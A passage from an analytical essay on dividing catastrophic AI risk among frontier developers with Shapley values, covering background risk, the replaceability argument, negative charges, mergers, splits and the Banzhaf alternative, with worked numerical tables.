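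It might be a better reason to charge A a fee. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that AI companies pay for one another's catastrophes, so that each has a motive to monitor its rivals and share safety technology. But under his default design, the company that caused the catastrophe pays first, and the others cover only what it can't pay. The Shapley value has no such order. A fee of five extra points might lead A to negotiate safety standards with B, while a breached ceiling could force A to shut down a model that is no more dangerous than before.

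A regulator could avoid this by refusing to admit B unless the total would stay within the budget, or by assigning risk in order of arrival. The second option leaves A at 6% and assigns 14% to B, which keeps the guarantee but gives up symmetry. It would also assign all of the extra risk to B if A had panicked instead of B.

### Risk with no developer active

All of this assumes that v(∅), the risk with no developer active, is zero. That is true by definition if the catastrophe is one that AI causes. But a regulator may care about engineered pandemics or cyberattacks from any source, and some of these would happen without AI developers. The increases in each order of arrival, and therefore the Shapley charges, then sum to v(N) − v(∅).

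If the background risk is 2% and the total is 12%, the developers' Shapley values sum to 10%. If a regulator with a 10% budget set ceilings that sum to 10%, every developer could comply while total risk reached 12%. To keep total risk within the budget B, the ceilings must sum to B − v(∅), where v(∅) is the background risk. In this case, that is 8%. If the background risk alone exceeds the budget, no ceilings on developers can keep total risk within it unless AI reduces the risk from other sources.

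Somebody must therefore decide who carries the other 2%. Ferey and Dehez assign zero harm to the "normal course of events", in which nobody has acted wrongfully, so wrongdoers pay only for the harm they add. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses Shapley values to trace an extreme event to the actions of individual agents, likewise measures risk from a safe baseline. Applying this approach to AI developers would leave the background risk with the public.

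That convention in effect puts the background first in the order of arrival, which matters if AI makes an existing danger worse. Suppose terrorists without AI create a 2% risk of catastrophe, AI without terrorists creates 1%, and the two together create 10%. If the background always comes first, developers are assigned 8 percentage points of the risk. If we treat the background as another player, its share is 5.5 points and the developers' share is 4.5. The government might accept the 5.5 points as its own share, since it is responsible for stopping terrorists. But this approach requires an estimate of AI risk in a world with no terrorists, which is even harder to imagine than a world with no AI companies.

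The background is also hard to measure. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) separate the cyber harm that would occur without AI from the harm that AI adds. They use an estimate of about $500 billion a year for the first, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A regulator who subtracted this figure from the total to estimate AI's contribution could easily be wrong by more than the contribution itself. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) avoid the subtraction in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* by modelling the change directly. For nine kinds of cyberattack, they estimate how AI changes the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm.

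A moving baseline causes a different problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. If a regulator updated the baseline every year to include all released models, the risk from those models would disappear from the developers' charges. Every developer could then stay under a ceiling while total risk rose. Ziosi and colleagues compare this danger to boiling a frog, and a fixed baseline prevents it.

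### Adding charges across hazards

Additivity lets a regulator calculate the charges for each hazard separately and then add them up. The table combines misuse, for which A and B are interchangeable, with loss of control, for which they are in the race described above. The figures are now expected losses in billions of dollars.

| Hazard | A alone | B alone | Both | A's Shapley charge | B's Shapley charge |
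|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss of control | 6 | 4 | 20 | 11 | 9 |
| Both hazards | 16 | 14 | 30 | 16 | 14 |

The charges in the last row are the same whether we apply the Shapley formula to the combined losses or add the two rows above. The combined risks appear simply to add, because the overlap in misuse happens to cancel the compounding in the race. But-for charges on the combined losses would therefore also be 16 and 14. A regulator who relied on them would be protected only by this coincidence, and a separate but-for budget for misuse would charge both companies zero.

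Expected losses add even when the hazards are correlated, provided that we count each harm once. If a pandemic kills everyone, for example, we don't count the same deaths again under a later loss of control. Probabilities generally don't add. If misuse has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and loss of control has an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.9 × 0.95) = 14.5%, not 15%. Anterola and colleagues add expected harm across different kinds of attack, but when an intruder can enter a network through either a phishing email or a software flaw, they combine the two probabilities as in the example above.

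Shapley charges for the separate probabilities would therefore sum to 15%, slightly more than the chance of a catastrophe. The sum can overstate the risk but never understate it, because the chance of at least one event is never greater than the sum of the separate chances. If each hazard stays within its share of the budget, the total risk therefore stays within the budget too. But a budget divided this way may be too strict to be useful if there are many large hazards. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, all 24 risks had a catastrophic probability above 5% even with cost-effective mitigations in place, so the probabilities sum to more than 120%.

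One solution is to split the possibilities into mutually exclusive outcomes: misuse alone (9.5%), loss of control alone (4.5%) and both (0.5%). These probabilities sum to 14.5%, as do the charges for the outcomes.

Additivity also matters in law, because it makes each party's share the same whether a court hears one case or two. Ferey and Dehez find the other three axioms obvious for the law and defend this one with an example. Three polluters poison a lake and destroy two fish farms. A and B are responsible for the damage to the first farm, and B and C for the second. Under the Restatement of Torts, courts should apportion separable harms separately. If the farms were worth $100,000 and $60,000, then under the Shapley value A would owe $50,000, B $80,000 and C $30,000, whether there were one case or two. An equal split among the contributors would give the same result in two cases, but in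 a single case each would owe about $53,000, so C would want two trials and B would want one.

### Averaging over rival risk models

Experts disagree about how AI risks combine, and additivity helps here too. Tarashev and colleagues point out that an authority can give each rival model of risk a weight and average the resulting Shapley charges. The answer is the same as if it had averaged the coalition risks first. (Strictly, this also requires that halving every risk halves every charge, which is true of the Shapley value.)

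Suppose one group of experts thinks A and B are in a race, with risks of 6% for A alone, 4% for B alone and 20% for both together. Another group thinks the risks simply add, with 2% for A, 8% for B and 10% for both. The Shapley charges for A and B are 11% and 9% under the first model, and 2% and 8% under the second. Averaging these charges with equal weight on each model gives 6.5% for A and 8.5% for B. Averaging the coalition risks first gives 4% for A, 6% for B and 15% for both, and the Shapley charges for these risks are again 6.5% and 8.5%.

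A split in proportion to stand-alone charges lacks this property. It gives 7% and 8% if we average the charges but 6% and 9% if we average the risks, so the developers could still argue over which to average after the experts had agreed on the weights.

The choice of weights can matter a great deal. Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts, and language models simulating experts, to estimate how much AI helps attackers. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the human experts, and the gap was wider for more capable AI systems. With additivity, a regulator can publish the charges under each set of estimates so that others can see how the charges change with the weights.

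The budget guarantee then applies only to the weighted average. With ceilings of 6.5% and 8.5%, both developers in the example comply with a 15% budget, but the risk is 20% if the experts who believe in the race are right. A regulator who wants to keep the risk within the budget under both models has to check the charges under each one.

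## The null player and the replaceable developer

A developer can answer any charge by pointing out that its rivals would have built the same systems without it. In full, the argument runs:

1. If we did not build this technology, our rivals would.
2. Our presence therefore adds nothing to the risk.
3. A developer that adds nothing should pay nothing.

AI companies often say that rivals would go ahead without them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Amodei also says that the leading American companies are usually no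 more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Anthropic's policy defines marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own risks are relatively lower in light of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". None of these statements claims that Anthropic adds no risk or owes nothing.

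The last step of the argument uses "adds nothing" in a weaker sense than the null-player axiom does. A null player adds nothing to any group, so v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S. If rivals would build the technology anyway, it follows only that the developer adds nothing to the group of all the others, so v(N) = v(N∖{i}). With ten developers, a given developer could join 512 groups, and the replaceability argument covers only one of them, which has a weight of one tenth in the Shapley charge.

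Recent work keeps the axiom just as strict. *It Pays to Brag?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) studies how to share credit for software, contracts and proofs that could have been produced in several ways. Its version of the axiom requires zero credit only for a contributor who adds nothing to any group, whichever way the work is produced. The paper calls all other contributors "influential".

Ferey and Dehez give an example of a true null player. While Able, Baker and Charlie are leaning on the car at the lookout, a man named Smith is driving too fast on a highway far away. Smith is behaving badly, but he doesn't change any group's ability to move the car. Able also adds nothing when Baker and Charlie are both pushing, but unlike Smith, he can turn a harmless push by Baker alone into a fatal one.

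A developer is redundant if, like Able, it adds no risk when all the others are present but adds some to a smaller group. If no developer ever lowers the risk, a redundant developer's share is always positive, because it is an average of the amounts the developer adds to different groups, and these are never negative and at least one is positive. The share may still be tiny. If one of ten developers adds 10 percentage points to a single group of four others and nothing to any other group, its share is less than 0.01 percentage points.

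Lawyers have a similar test, the "necessary element of a sufficient set" (NESS) test developed by the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under this test, conduct is a cause of a harm if some set of acts that includes it was enough to produce the harm and would not have been enough without it. When the harm either happens or doesn't, and nobody's conduct helps prevent it, the people who pass this test are exactly those who are not null players.

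### How small a contribution can be

Whether a contributor is a null player depends on who else is involved, as asbestos cases show. Ferey and Dehez quote the legal scholar Michael Green, who imagines that 100 units of exposure are enough to cause lung cancer and that 21 defendants each supplied 5 units. As with the five asbestos mines, no single defendant was necessary. Each defendant arrives twentieth, bringing the total to 100 units, in one order out of 21, so each owes 1/21 of the loss.

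Green then considers a case with only two defendants, one supplying 100 units and the other 5. The smaller one adds nothing, either alone or after the larger one, so it is a null player and owes nothing, although it supplied as much asbestos as each of the 21.

A small AI developer would rarely be able to prove that it was a null player, whose models could never give an attacker enough help to matter, because nobody knows the thresholds for AI catastrophes. The smaller asbestos defendant's defence depends on knowing the threshold exactly. If every threshold from 0 to 105 units were equally likely, the risk from any group would be proportional to the asbestos it supplied, and that defendant would owe 5/105, or 1/21 again.

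### An 80% chance of dangerous AI

*Marginal risk is BS*, a post in AI researcher David Krueger's newsletter, attacks the replaceability argument. Krueger compares an AI company to a laboratory whose careless experiments on dangerous viruses have a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Learning that another laboratory is just as careless would not make this acceptable. Krueger thinks "everyone else is doing it" is sometimes a good excuse, but not for putting everyone's life at risk. He also thinks the excuse discourages cooperation, because companies that accept it treat as normal a situation they should be working together to prevent.

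The laboratory example is weaker than it looks because the two risks hardly overlap. If they are independent, adding the second laboratory raises the monthly risk from 1% to 1.99%, so even the but-for charge for each laboratory is 0.99 percentage points. A careless laboratory that calculated its marginal risk correctly would still have to admit to nearly all of its own risk.

Krueger also objects on practical grounds that a company can make any increase in marginal risk look acceptable by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. A limit on how fast marginal risk may rise would prevent this, but he has not seen anyone propose one.

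He also argued that, with only three to ten leading developers, the marginal risk from each should be only three to ten times lower than the total risk. A commenter showed that it could be far lower. Suppose that each of three developers independently has an 80% chance of building AI that could kill everyone and, if it does, a 10% chance of having aligned it well enough by then that it won't. Whichever developer builds such AI first decides the outcome, because a well-aligned system would stop later ones from doing harm.

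With one developer, the risk is 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. With two, the chance that at least one succeeds in building the AI is 96%, so the risk is 0.96 × 0.9 = 86.4%. With three, the risk is 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28%.

| Place in the order | Risk before | Risk after | Developer adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 72% | 72 points |
| Second | 72% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| Third | 86.4% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

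The but-for charge is therefore 2.88%, about a thirtieth of the total. The three but-for charges sum to 8.64%, which leaves more than 80 percentage points of the risk unassigned. The Shapley charge is the average of the last column, 29.76%, which is exactly a third of the total. Krueger's first estimate was therefore wrong for marginal risk but right for the Shapley charge.

Krueger accepted the correction and noted that his estimate is more accurate when the risks are smaller. A footnote to the post now gives two reasons why the estimate is too high. If two AI systems go rogue and either alone would have killed everyone, the other makes no difference. The risks are also correlated, because the developers use similar technology, which may be unsafe for all of them if it is unsafe for one. However, more developers also mean more competition, which might lead them to take more risks.

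Correlation helps the replaceability argument more than the size of the risk does. Suppose that each of three developers would create a 10% risk alone:

| How the risks are related | Total risk | But-for charge, each | Shapley charge, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 27.1% | 8.1% | 9.03% |
| Perfectly correlated | 10% | 0% | 3.33% |

In the second row, the technology is either safe for everyone or unsafe for everyone, so once one developer has used it, the others add no risk. Each of the three can therefore truthfully say that the risk would be the same without it. However, none is a null player, because each would create the full 10% risk if it were the only developer.

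### Four kinds of overdetermined harm

The developers in these examples are identical, so an equal split would give the same charges. Ferey and Dehez sort harms with more causes than necessary by whether each person's act was necessary for the harm, and whether it was enough to cause it alone. Two fires that merge are the simplest kind. Their other cases involve three people:

- Three men push a car when two would be enough.
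- Three firms poison a pond of salmon, which die if the concentration exceeds 75 units. Firm 1 pours in 50 units, and firms 2 and 3 pour in 30 each.
- A bridge collapses under 16 units of weight. The train weighs 10, and A has left a load of 6 on the bridge, B a load of 3 and C a load of 3.
- A force of 10 in either direction destroys a car. A pushes with a force of 5 and B with 20, while C pulls the other way with 15.

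Ferey and Dehez calculate the Shapley charges for the first car and the pond, and the same formula gives the other two:

| Case | Groups that cause the harm | But-for charges | Shapley charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car pushed by three | Any two, or all three | 0, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Pond | Firm 1 with at least one other | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
| Bridge | A alone, B with C, or any group containing these | 0, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 |
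| Push and pull | Every group except A alone and B with C | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

In the pond, firms 2 and 3 each push the concentration over the limit in only one of the six orders of arrival, when they come second, right after firm 1. Firm 1 does so in the other four. Under the but-for test, firm 1 would pay for all the salmon. Ferey and Dehez think this could hardly be fair, since firm 1 could not have killed the fish alone.

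The pond resembles an industry in which one company leads and others follow. Suppose the leader publishes a training method but lacks the computing power to build a dangerous model with it. Two followers have the computing power but need the method, and one dangerous model is enough to create a 12% risk. The Shapley value assigns 8 percentage points of that risk to the leader and 2 to each follower. A follower can truthfully say that the other would have built the model anyway, but it is still assigned a share because it would have made the difference if it had been the only one to use the method.

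The leader might reply that the followers would soon have found the method themselves. If each follower would have done so even without the other, then each can create the full 12% risk alone, and the leader adds no risk to any group. The leader is then a null player, and the Shapley value assigns 6% to each follower. The replaceability argument works in this case, but the leader has to show much more than that somebody would have built the model. If the followers would have needed several extra years, the leader still adds risk over any period that ends before they catch up.

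The bridge has the same Shapley charges as the pond because the two cases are duals, and the Shapley value gives a pattern of risk and its dual the same charges. Firm 1 was necessary but not sufficient for the death of the salmon, whereas A was sufficient but not necessary for the collapse of the bridge. Under the but-for test, firm 1 would bear the full charge and A would bear none.

In the last case, B and C would each have destroyed the car alone, but together they exert a net force of only 5. If either arrives right after the other, it prevents the harm, so its marginal contribution is negative.

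### Developers that lower the risk

One commenter told Krueger that he had missed the real justification for working on advanced AI, which is that people believe their own contribution makes a good future more likely. Krueger replied that he was criticizing the general acceptance of marginal risk as a standard, rather than anyone's personal reasons.

Amodei makes the commenter's case for Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He writes that a careful AI developer can make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist. Other developers can copy its published safety techniques, and the best recruits will press them to match its standards. Amodei asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of its practices persuaded them. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

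This amounts to claiming that Anthropic's but-for charge is negative. Its Shapley charge could still be positive, because the benefits Amodei describes depend on other developers. If Anthropic were the only developer, no one else could copy its techniques, and its own models would still carry some risk.

Suppose a reckless developer, A, would create a 20% risk alone, and a careful one, B, would create a 4% risk alone. When both are active, A adopts some of B's safeguards and the total risk is 16%.

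| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 points | −4 points |
| B, then A | 12 points | 4 points |
| Average (Shapley charge) | 16 points | 0 points |

B's share of the risk is zero, but B is not a null player. It adds four points of risk when it is the only developer and removes four when A is already present, and the two effects cancel. The null-player axiom gives null players a share of zero, but it does not imply the converse. B's zero share is also less secure than a null player's, because it would rise if A adopted those safeguards without B's example.

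With two developers, B's charge is negative whenever B's presence lowers A's risk by more than the risk B would create alone. Suppose A alone would create a 20% risk and B alone 4%, but B's influence would bring the total down to 10% when both are present. B would add four points when it came first and remove ten when it came second, so its charge would be (4 − 10)/2 = −3%. A's charge would be (20 + 6)/2 = 13%, more than the actual risk of 10%, because A would have created 20% without B.

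A negative charge is a credit, so if the charges were taxes, the regulator would pay B. Under a risk budget of 10%, A could have a ceiling of 13% and B a ceiling of −3%, which would oblige B to keep reducing the risk from A. A's ceiling would then depend on B, because the total risk would return to 20% if B closed down.

### Cutting negative charges off at zero

Many regulators would rather charge B nothing than pay an AI company. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021), an economic analysis of tort law, has a similar cut-off. Lando and Schweizer treat an act as negligent only if the act increases the harm, so under their but-for rule nobody's liability can fall below zero.

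If we apply the cut-off to the Shapley charges in the last example, A's charge is 13% and B's is zero. The charges then sum to 13% although the risk is 10%, so efficiency fails. The budget guarantee still holds, because removing negative charges can only increase the sum. But developers within a budget of 12% would appear to have exceeded it.

A regulator could restore the total by lowering A's charge to 10%, but A would then receive all the benefit of B's safety work. Suppose B makes a further improvement that reduces the total from 10% to 8%. Without a cut-off, A's charge falls from 13% to 12% and B's from −3% to −4%, so they share the benefit equally. With the cut-off and the adjustment, A's charge falls from 10% to 8% and B's stays at zero.

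Additivity also fails. Suppose B's charge is $3 billion for misuse and −$3 billion for loss of control. If the regulator combines the hazards before applying the cut-off, B owes nothing. If it applies the cut-off to each hazard separately, B owes $3 billion. B would then have a reason to dispute how the regulator grouped the hazards, and additivity is supposed to prevent such disputes.

Another of Lando and Schweizer's cases shows why someone might accept these drawbacks. A doctor prescribes the wrong drug, and a nurse carelessly forgets to give it. The drug would have killed the patient, who instead suffers a setback from the lack of treatment. Suppose death is a loss of 100 and the setback a loss of 20. If only the doctor had made a mistake, the nurse would have given the wrong drug and the loss would have been 100. If only the nurse had made a mistake, the patient would have missed the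 right drug and the loss would have been 20. The doctor's Shapley charge is therefore (100 + 0)/2 = 50, and the nurse's is (20 − 80)/2 = −30.

The charges sum to 20, as they should, but the doctor is charged two and a half times the actual loss and the nurse is rewarded for forgetting a patient's medicine. A developer could also earn a credit by accident, for example if its unreliable products made the public wary of a more dangerous rival. The Shapley value cannot distinguish this from deliberate safety work. A regulator that cared about the difference could refuse credits for accidental benefits but grant them for safety techniques that rivals had demonstrably adopted.

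### If the rivals really are fixed

The replaceability argument is most persuasive when a developer is deciding whether to continue. In the 80% example, if the other two developers will carry on regardless, it can choose only between a risk of 89.28% if it stays and 86.4% if it leaves. The other terms in its Shapley charge, 72 and 14.4 points, apply to cases with fewer rivals, which it cannot bring about. Anyone who read its 29.76% charge as the risk it could remove by leaving would be badly misled, because leaving would remove only 2.88 points.

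You (2026), in *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, proves a related point about AI models. He measures how much of a model's behaviour no fixed mixture of the other available models could reproduce. A model can score zero on this measure, so that users could be sent to the others with no change in the average response, and still have a positive Shapley value. You concludes that the Shapley value is suited to sharing rewards fairly and not to finding models that could be removed without loss. (A model that behaves just like its rivals may still add risk, for example by exposing its own customers to accidents.)

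Defenders of the Shapley charge can accept all this, since they use the charge to divide the risk and not to predict the effect of one developer's departure. Each of the three developers can truthfully say that its own departure would remove only 2.88 points, but the departure of all three would remove 89.28.

The assumption that rivals' behaviour is fixed is also doubtful. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a model in which Anthropic's recent six-week delay in training its next system postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. This suggests that one company's delay matters little, but Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, so the estimate does not show what would happen if the company were absent. Lifland favours a pause in AI research partly because it would show China that the United States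 was serious about a deal. This could work only if Chinese developers or their government would respond.

Amodei's case for Anthropic also assumes that rivals respond to what it does. A company cannot consistently claim both that its rivals will behave the same way whatever it does and that it makes them safer. It could claim that rivals will build AI in any case but that its example affects how carefully they do so. It would then have to count all its effects on them, including any acceleration of the race.

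Even if a company cannot influence its rivals, a regulator may be able to. The regulator can treat developers beyond its reach as part of the background risk and divide only the rest. In the 80% example, the charges then depend on how many of the three developers it can regulate:

| Developers within reach | Background risk | Risk to divide | Shapley charge, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0% | 89.28% | 29.76% |
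| Two | 72% | 17.28% | 8.64% |
| One | 86.4% | 2.88% | 2.88% |

The Shapley charge equals the but-for charge only in the last row. Anthropic in effect chooses that row when it calls the risks from other AI systems unavoidable in its policy. This may be reasonable for a company acting alone, but not for a government with authority over several developers. If two of the three developers were American and the third Chinese, an American regulator might begin with the middle row. A treaty that brought the Chinese developer under the same rules would then raise each American company's charge from 8.64% to 29.76%, although neither had become more dangerous.

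## Symmetry when substitutes enter, split or merge

Because of symmetry, a developer's charge depends on how many substitutes the regulator counts. Suppose A, B and C are perfect substitutes, so the risk is 12% whether one, two or all three are active. Whichever developer comes first in an ordering adds all 12 percentage points, and each comes first in a third of the orderings, so each has a Shapley charge of 4%.

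The charges change if a fourth substitute enters, if A splits into two companies that could each create the full risk, or if A and B merge:

| Event | Shapley charges |
|---|---|
| None | A 4%, B 4%, C 4% |
| D enters | A 3%, B 3%, C 3%, D 3% |
| A splits | A's two successors 3% each (6% together), B 3%, C 3% |
| A and B merge | Merged company 6%, C 6% |

The total risk is 12% in every row.

When D enters by copying the incumbents, each incumbent's share falls from 4% to 3%, although the total risk is unchanged. D adds nothing to that total, but its share is also 3% because it is redundant rather than a null player, meaning that it would add risk if the incumbents were absent. If the regulator had divided a 12% risk budget into three ceilings of 4%, it could lower each ceiling to 3% and give D the same ceiling, and all four would comply. The incumbents would have reason to welcome more imitators,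 since with ten developers each share would be only 1.2%.

A merger helps the companies that merge at the expense of the one left out. If A and B merge, they together owe 6% instead of 8%, and C's charge rises from 4% to 6% although C has done nothing. A split does the reverse. If a court broke up A to increase competition, A's successors would together owe one and a half times what A owed, and B and C would each owe one percentage point less.

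### A reward for copying becomes a penalty

Markets for training data have a related problem, because a seller can submit the same dataset under several names. Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) study this in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*. They assume that the value of data is submodular and that a second copy adds nothing to any group that already has one. They prove that if the market pays Shapley values, the seller's total payment never falls as the seller adds copies, and it approaches what the dataset would be worth alone.

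The proof for two copies is short because only the first to arrive adds anything. In any order of arrival, every other seller ahead of the first copy is also ahead of the second. By submodularity, the first copy therefore adds at least as much as either copy would in its own position if the other were absent. Averaged over all orders, a single copy would add the seller's original Shapley value, so the two copies' combined value cannot be lower.

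In an example from Han and colleagues, a seller adds 3 units of value if it comes first of three, 2 on average if it comes second and 1 if it comes last. Each amount has a weight of 1/3, so the seller earns 2. If it submits a duplicate, the weights become 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and it earns 2⅓.

A developer is charged its share instead of receiving it, so the same theorem implies that copying itself raises its total charge when risks overlap. If A split into ten perfect substitutes, they would make up ten of twelve developers and be charged 10% between them. With more copies, their total would approach 12%, A's stand-alone charge.

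When risks compound, the inequality in the proof reverses, and a developer can lower its combined charge by adding duplicates. In the earlier race, A alone would create a 6% risk, B alone 4% and both together 20%, and A's charge was 11%. Suppose A registers a subsidiary that has the same models and adds no risk when A is active. At least one of A's two companies arrives before B in two thirds of the orders, and together they add 6 points. In the other third, B comes first and A's companies add 16. Their combined charge is 9.33%, and B's charge rises from 9% to 10.67%. With enough such subsidiaries, A could bring its combined charge close to 6% and leave B with nearly all the extra risk created by the race.

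Real copies would differ a little. Han and colleagues account for this by assuming that each altered copy adds at most a small amount, ε, to a group that already contains another copy. The seller then gains at most ε more per copy than from exact duplication. A developer's copies might add more than that if each had its own customers and could cause its own accidents.

### When a merger raises the charge

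Merging can raise the combined charge as well as lower it. Each of the three men leaning on the car at the lookout owes a third of the loss. If Able and Baker act as one man, they can move the car without Charlie, who becomes a null player. The pair then owes the whole loss instead of two thirds. The same would happen if an attack required models from any two of three companies and two of those companies merged.

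Segal (2003) shows in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* that merging raises two players' joint share if the other players reduce the complementarity between them, and lowers it if the others increase it. Complementarity here means what the two add together minus the sum of what each would add separately. Without Charlie, Able and Baker are complements, because neither can move the car alone. With Charlie pushing, either of them is enough, so they become substitutes and a merger raises their share. For the three AI developers, A and B overlap by 12 points when C is absent, but neither adds anything when C is present. C therefore increases their complementarity from −12 to zero, so a merger lowers their charge.

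With three developers, the change in the charge depends only on the piece for all three in the proof of Shapley's theorem. A and B together carry two thirds of this piece before the merger, and the merged company carries half afterwards, so their combined charge changes by minus one sixth of the piece. For the perfect substitutes, the piece is +12 points, so the merger lowers their charge by 2 points. For the car, the piece is −2 times the loss, so the merger raises their charge by a third of the loss.

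For the independent developers with risks of 10%, 10% and 2%, the three-way interaction is only +0.02 percentage points, and merging would save the two larger developers about 0.003 points. Besner (2021) proves in *Disjointly and jointly productive players and the Shapley value* that if neither of two players changes what the other adds to any group, merging them doesn't change anyone's charge. A regulator therefore need not worry much about mergers between developers whose risks are small and independent.

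### Acting together without merging

Two companies can also act as one while remaining separate. Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, studied proxy agreements, under which one player acts with the power of both and the other becomes a null player. As Besner explains, this has the same effect on Shapley values as a merger. Haller found that a proxy agreement can reduce two players' joint Shapley value in votes where some players have more votes than others, but never in majority votes where everyone has one vote. The car example is like a majority vote, since it takes two of the three men to move the car.

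Under an association agreement, a coalition that includes either player gets the contributions of both. Haller showed that this reduces the two players' joint Shapley value even when everyone has one vote, provided that the number of votes needed to pass a proposal is high enough.

This second result is more worrying for AI. Suppose three companies, A, B and C, each hold one ingredient of a dangerous system, and it takes all three ingredients to create a 12% risk. Each company's charge is 4%. A and B then give each other their ingredients, so that C and either one of them are enough to create the risk. This is the same pattern as the poisoned pond, with C in place of firm 1, so C's charge rises to 8% and A's and B's fall to 2% each. A and B have cut their combined charge from 8% to 4% by making the risk harder to remove, since shutting down A alone would no longer end it.

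### The same shares whether one is enough or all are necessary

The Shapley value gives the three companies with one ingredient each the same charges as three perfect substitutes, although the two situations call for different action:

| | Any one is enough | All three are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 12% | 12% |
| Stand-alone charge, each | 12% | 0% |
| But-for charge, each | 0% | 12% |
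| Shapley charge, each | 4% | 4% |
| Risk if one developer leaves | 12% | 0% |

Abe (2026) shows in *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* that these two patterns are duals. The dual, v*, gives the risk that each group would remove by shutting down. If any one developer is enough to create the risk, the risk disappears only when all three shut down. The dual is therefore 12% for the full group and zero for every smaller one, the same pattern as when all three are necessary. Abe explains that in a vote, the original game describes a group's power to pass a proposal and the dual describes its power to block one.

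Giving every pattern and its dual the same charges is a property called self-duality. To prove that the Shapley value has it, consider what developer i adds to a group S in the dual:

v*(S ∪ {i}) − v*(S) = v(N∖S) − v(N∖(S ∪ {i})).

The right-hand side is what i adds, in the original pattern, to the group of all other developers outside S. If S contains the developers that arrive before i, that group contains those that arrive after it. So i adds the same amount in the dual as it would in the original if the order of arrival were reversed. Every order has exactly one reverse, so i's average contribution over all orders is the same in both patterns.

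Splitting also has the same effect in both patterns. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, describe two data sellers who each receive half of a payment because their data is useful only together. If one seller divides its data into two parts and both are indispensable, its share rises to two thirds. If one of two perfect substitutes split into two, its share of the risk would also rise from half to two thirds.

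Because the Shapley value is self-dual, the charges are the same whether a catastrophe requires all of A, B and C or only one of them, but a regulator needs to know which is true. Suppose it would cost $1 billion to make A safe, $2 billion for B and $3 billion for C. If all three are necessary for a catastrophe, the regulator can remove the whole risk by spending $1 billion on A. If any one is enough, it must spend all $6 billion, and the first $5 billion does not reduce the risk.

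However, any rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry would charge each developer 4% in both cases, because the developers are interchangeable and the total is 12%. Self-duality makes a difference only when the developers are not all alike, as with the bridge and the pond. A rule that splits the loss in proportion to stand-alone charges, or equally if those are all zero, would charge A for the whole bridge but each firm for a third of the salmon.

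But that rule would be a worse guide to where to intervene. Stopping firm 1 would have saved the salmon, but removing A's load would not have saved the bridge. It seems better to use the charge only to divide the risk, and to choose whom to stop by how much the risk would fall if each developer or group of developers shut down.

### Giving up efficiency: the Banzhaf value

No rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry can be neutral to every merger. If the total risk is 12%, such a rule must assign 4% each to three perfect substitutes but 6% each to two, so any two of the three can reduce their combined share from 8% to 6% by merging. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) prove in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* that this conflict remains even when the games are restricted to convex ones, where risks compound.

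The Banzhaf value, which weights every group of other players equally, avoids the conflict by giving up efficiency. When two players merge, the merged player's Banzhaf value is the sum of their separate values. Haller proved that proxy and association agreements between two players also leave that sum unchanged. Three perfect substitutes each have a Banzhaf charge of 3%. If A splits into two, the four developers each have a charge of 1.5%, so A's total is still 3%.

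The price is a shortfall that grows with the number of substitutes. Each of n perfect substitutes adds risk only to the empty group, which is one of the 2ⁿ⁻¹ groups it could join. The charges therefore sum to n/2ⁿ⁻¹ of the total:

| Number of substitutes | Share of the risk that the charges cover |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 10 | 2% |

With ten substitutes and a total risk of 12%, the charges would sum to about 0.23%.

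The neutrality also holds only for splits into two. Han and colleagues prove that each copy after the first lowers the copier's total Banzhaf value, which approaches zero. They consider this an advantage because it means data sellers gain nothing by copying. But a developer that is charged for its share would want as many copies as possible. If A registered as ten companies, its total charge would fall from 3% to about 0.06%. Han and colleagues also propose a "Robust Shapley value", which gives less weight to small groups and has the same weakness when the shares are charges. It would charge three substitutes 2% each, which together covers only half of the total risk, and A could reduce its own charge to 1.2% by splitting into three.

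The regulator also cannot simply scale the Banzhaf charges up until they sum to the total, because perfect substitutes would then owe equal shares of 12% again, and A's combined charge would rise from 4% to 6% if it split.

### Dividing the risk among corporate groups first

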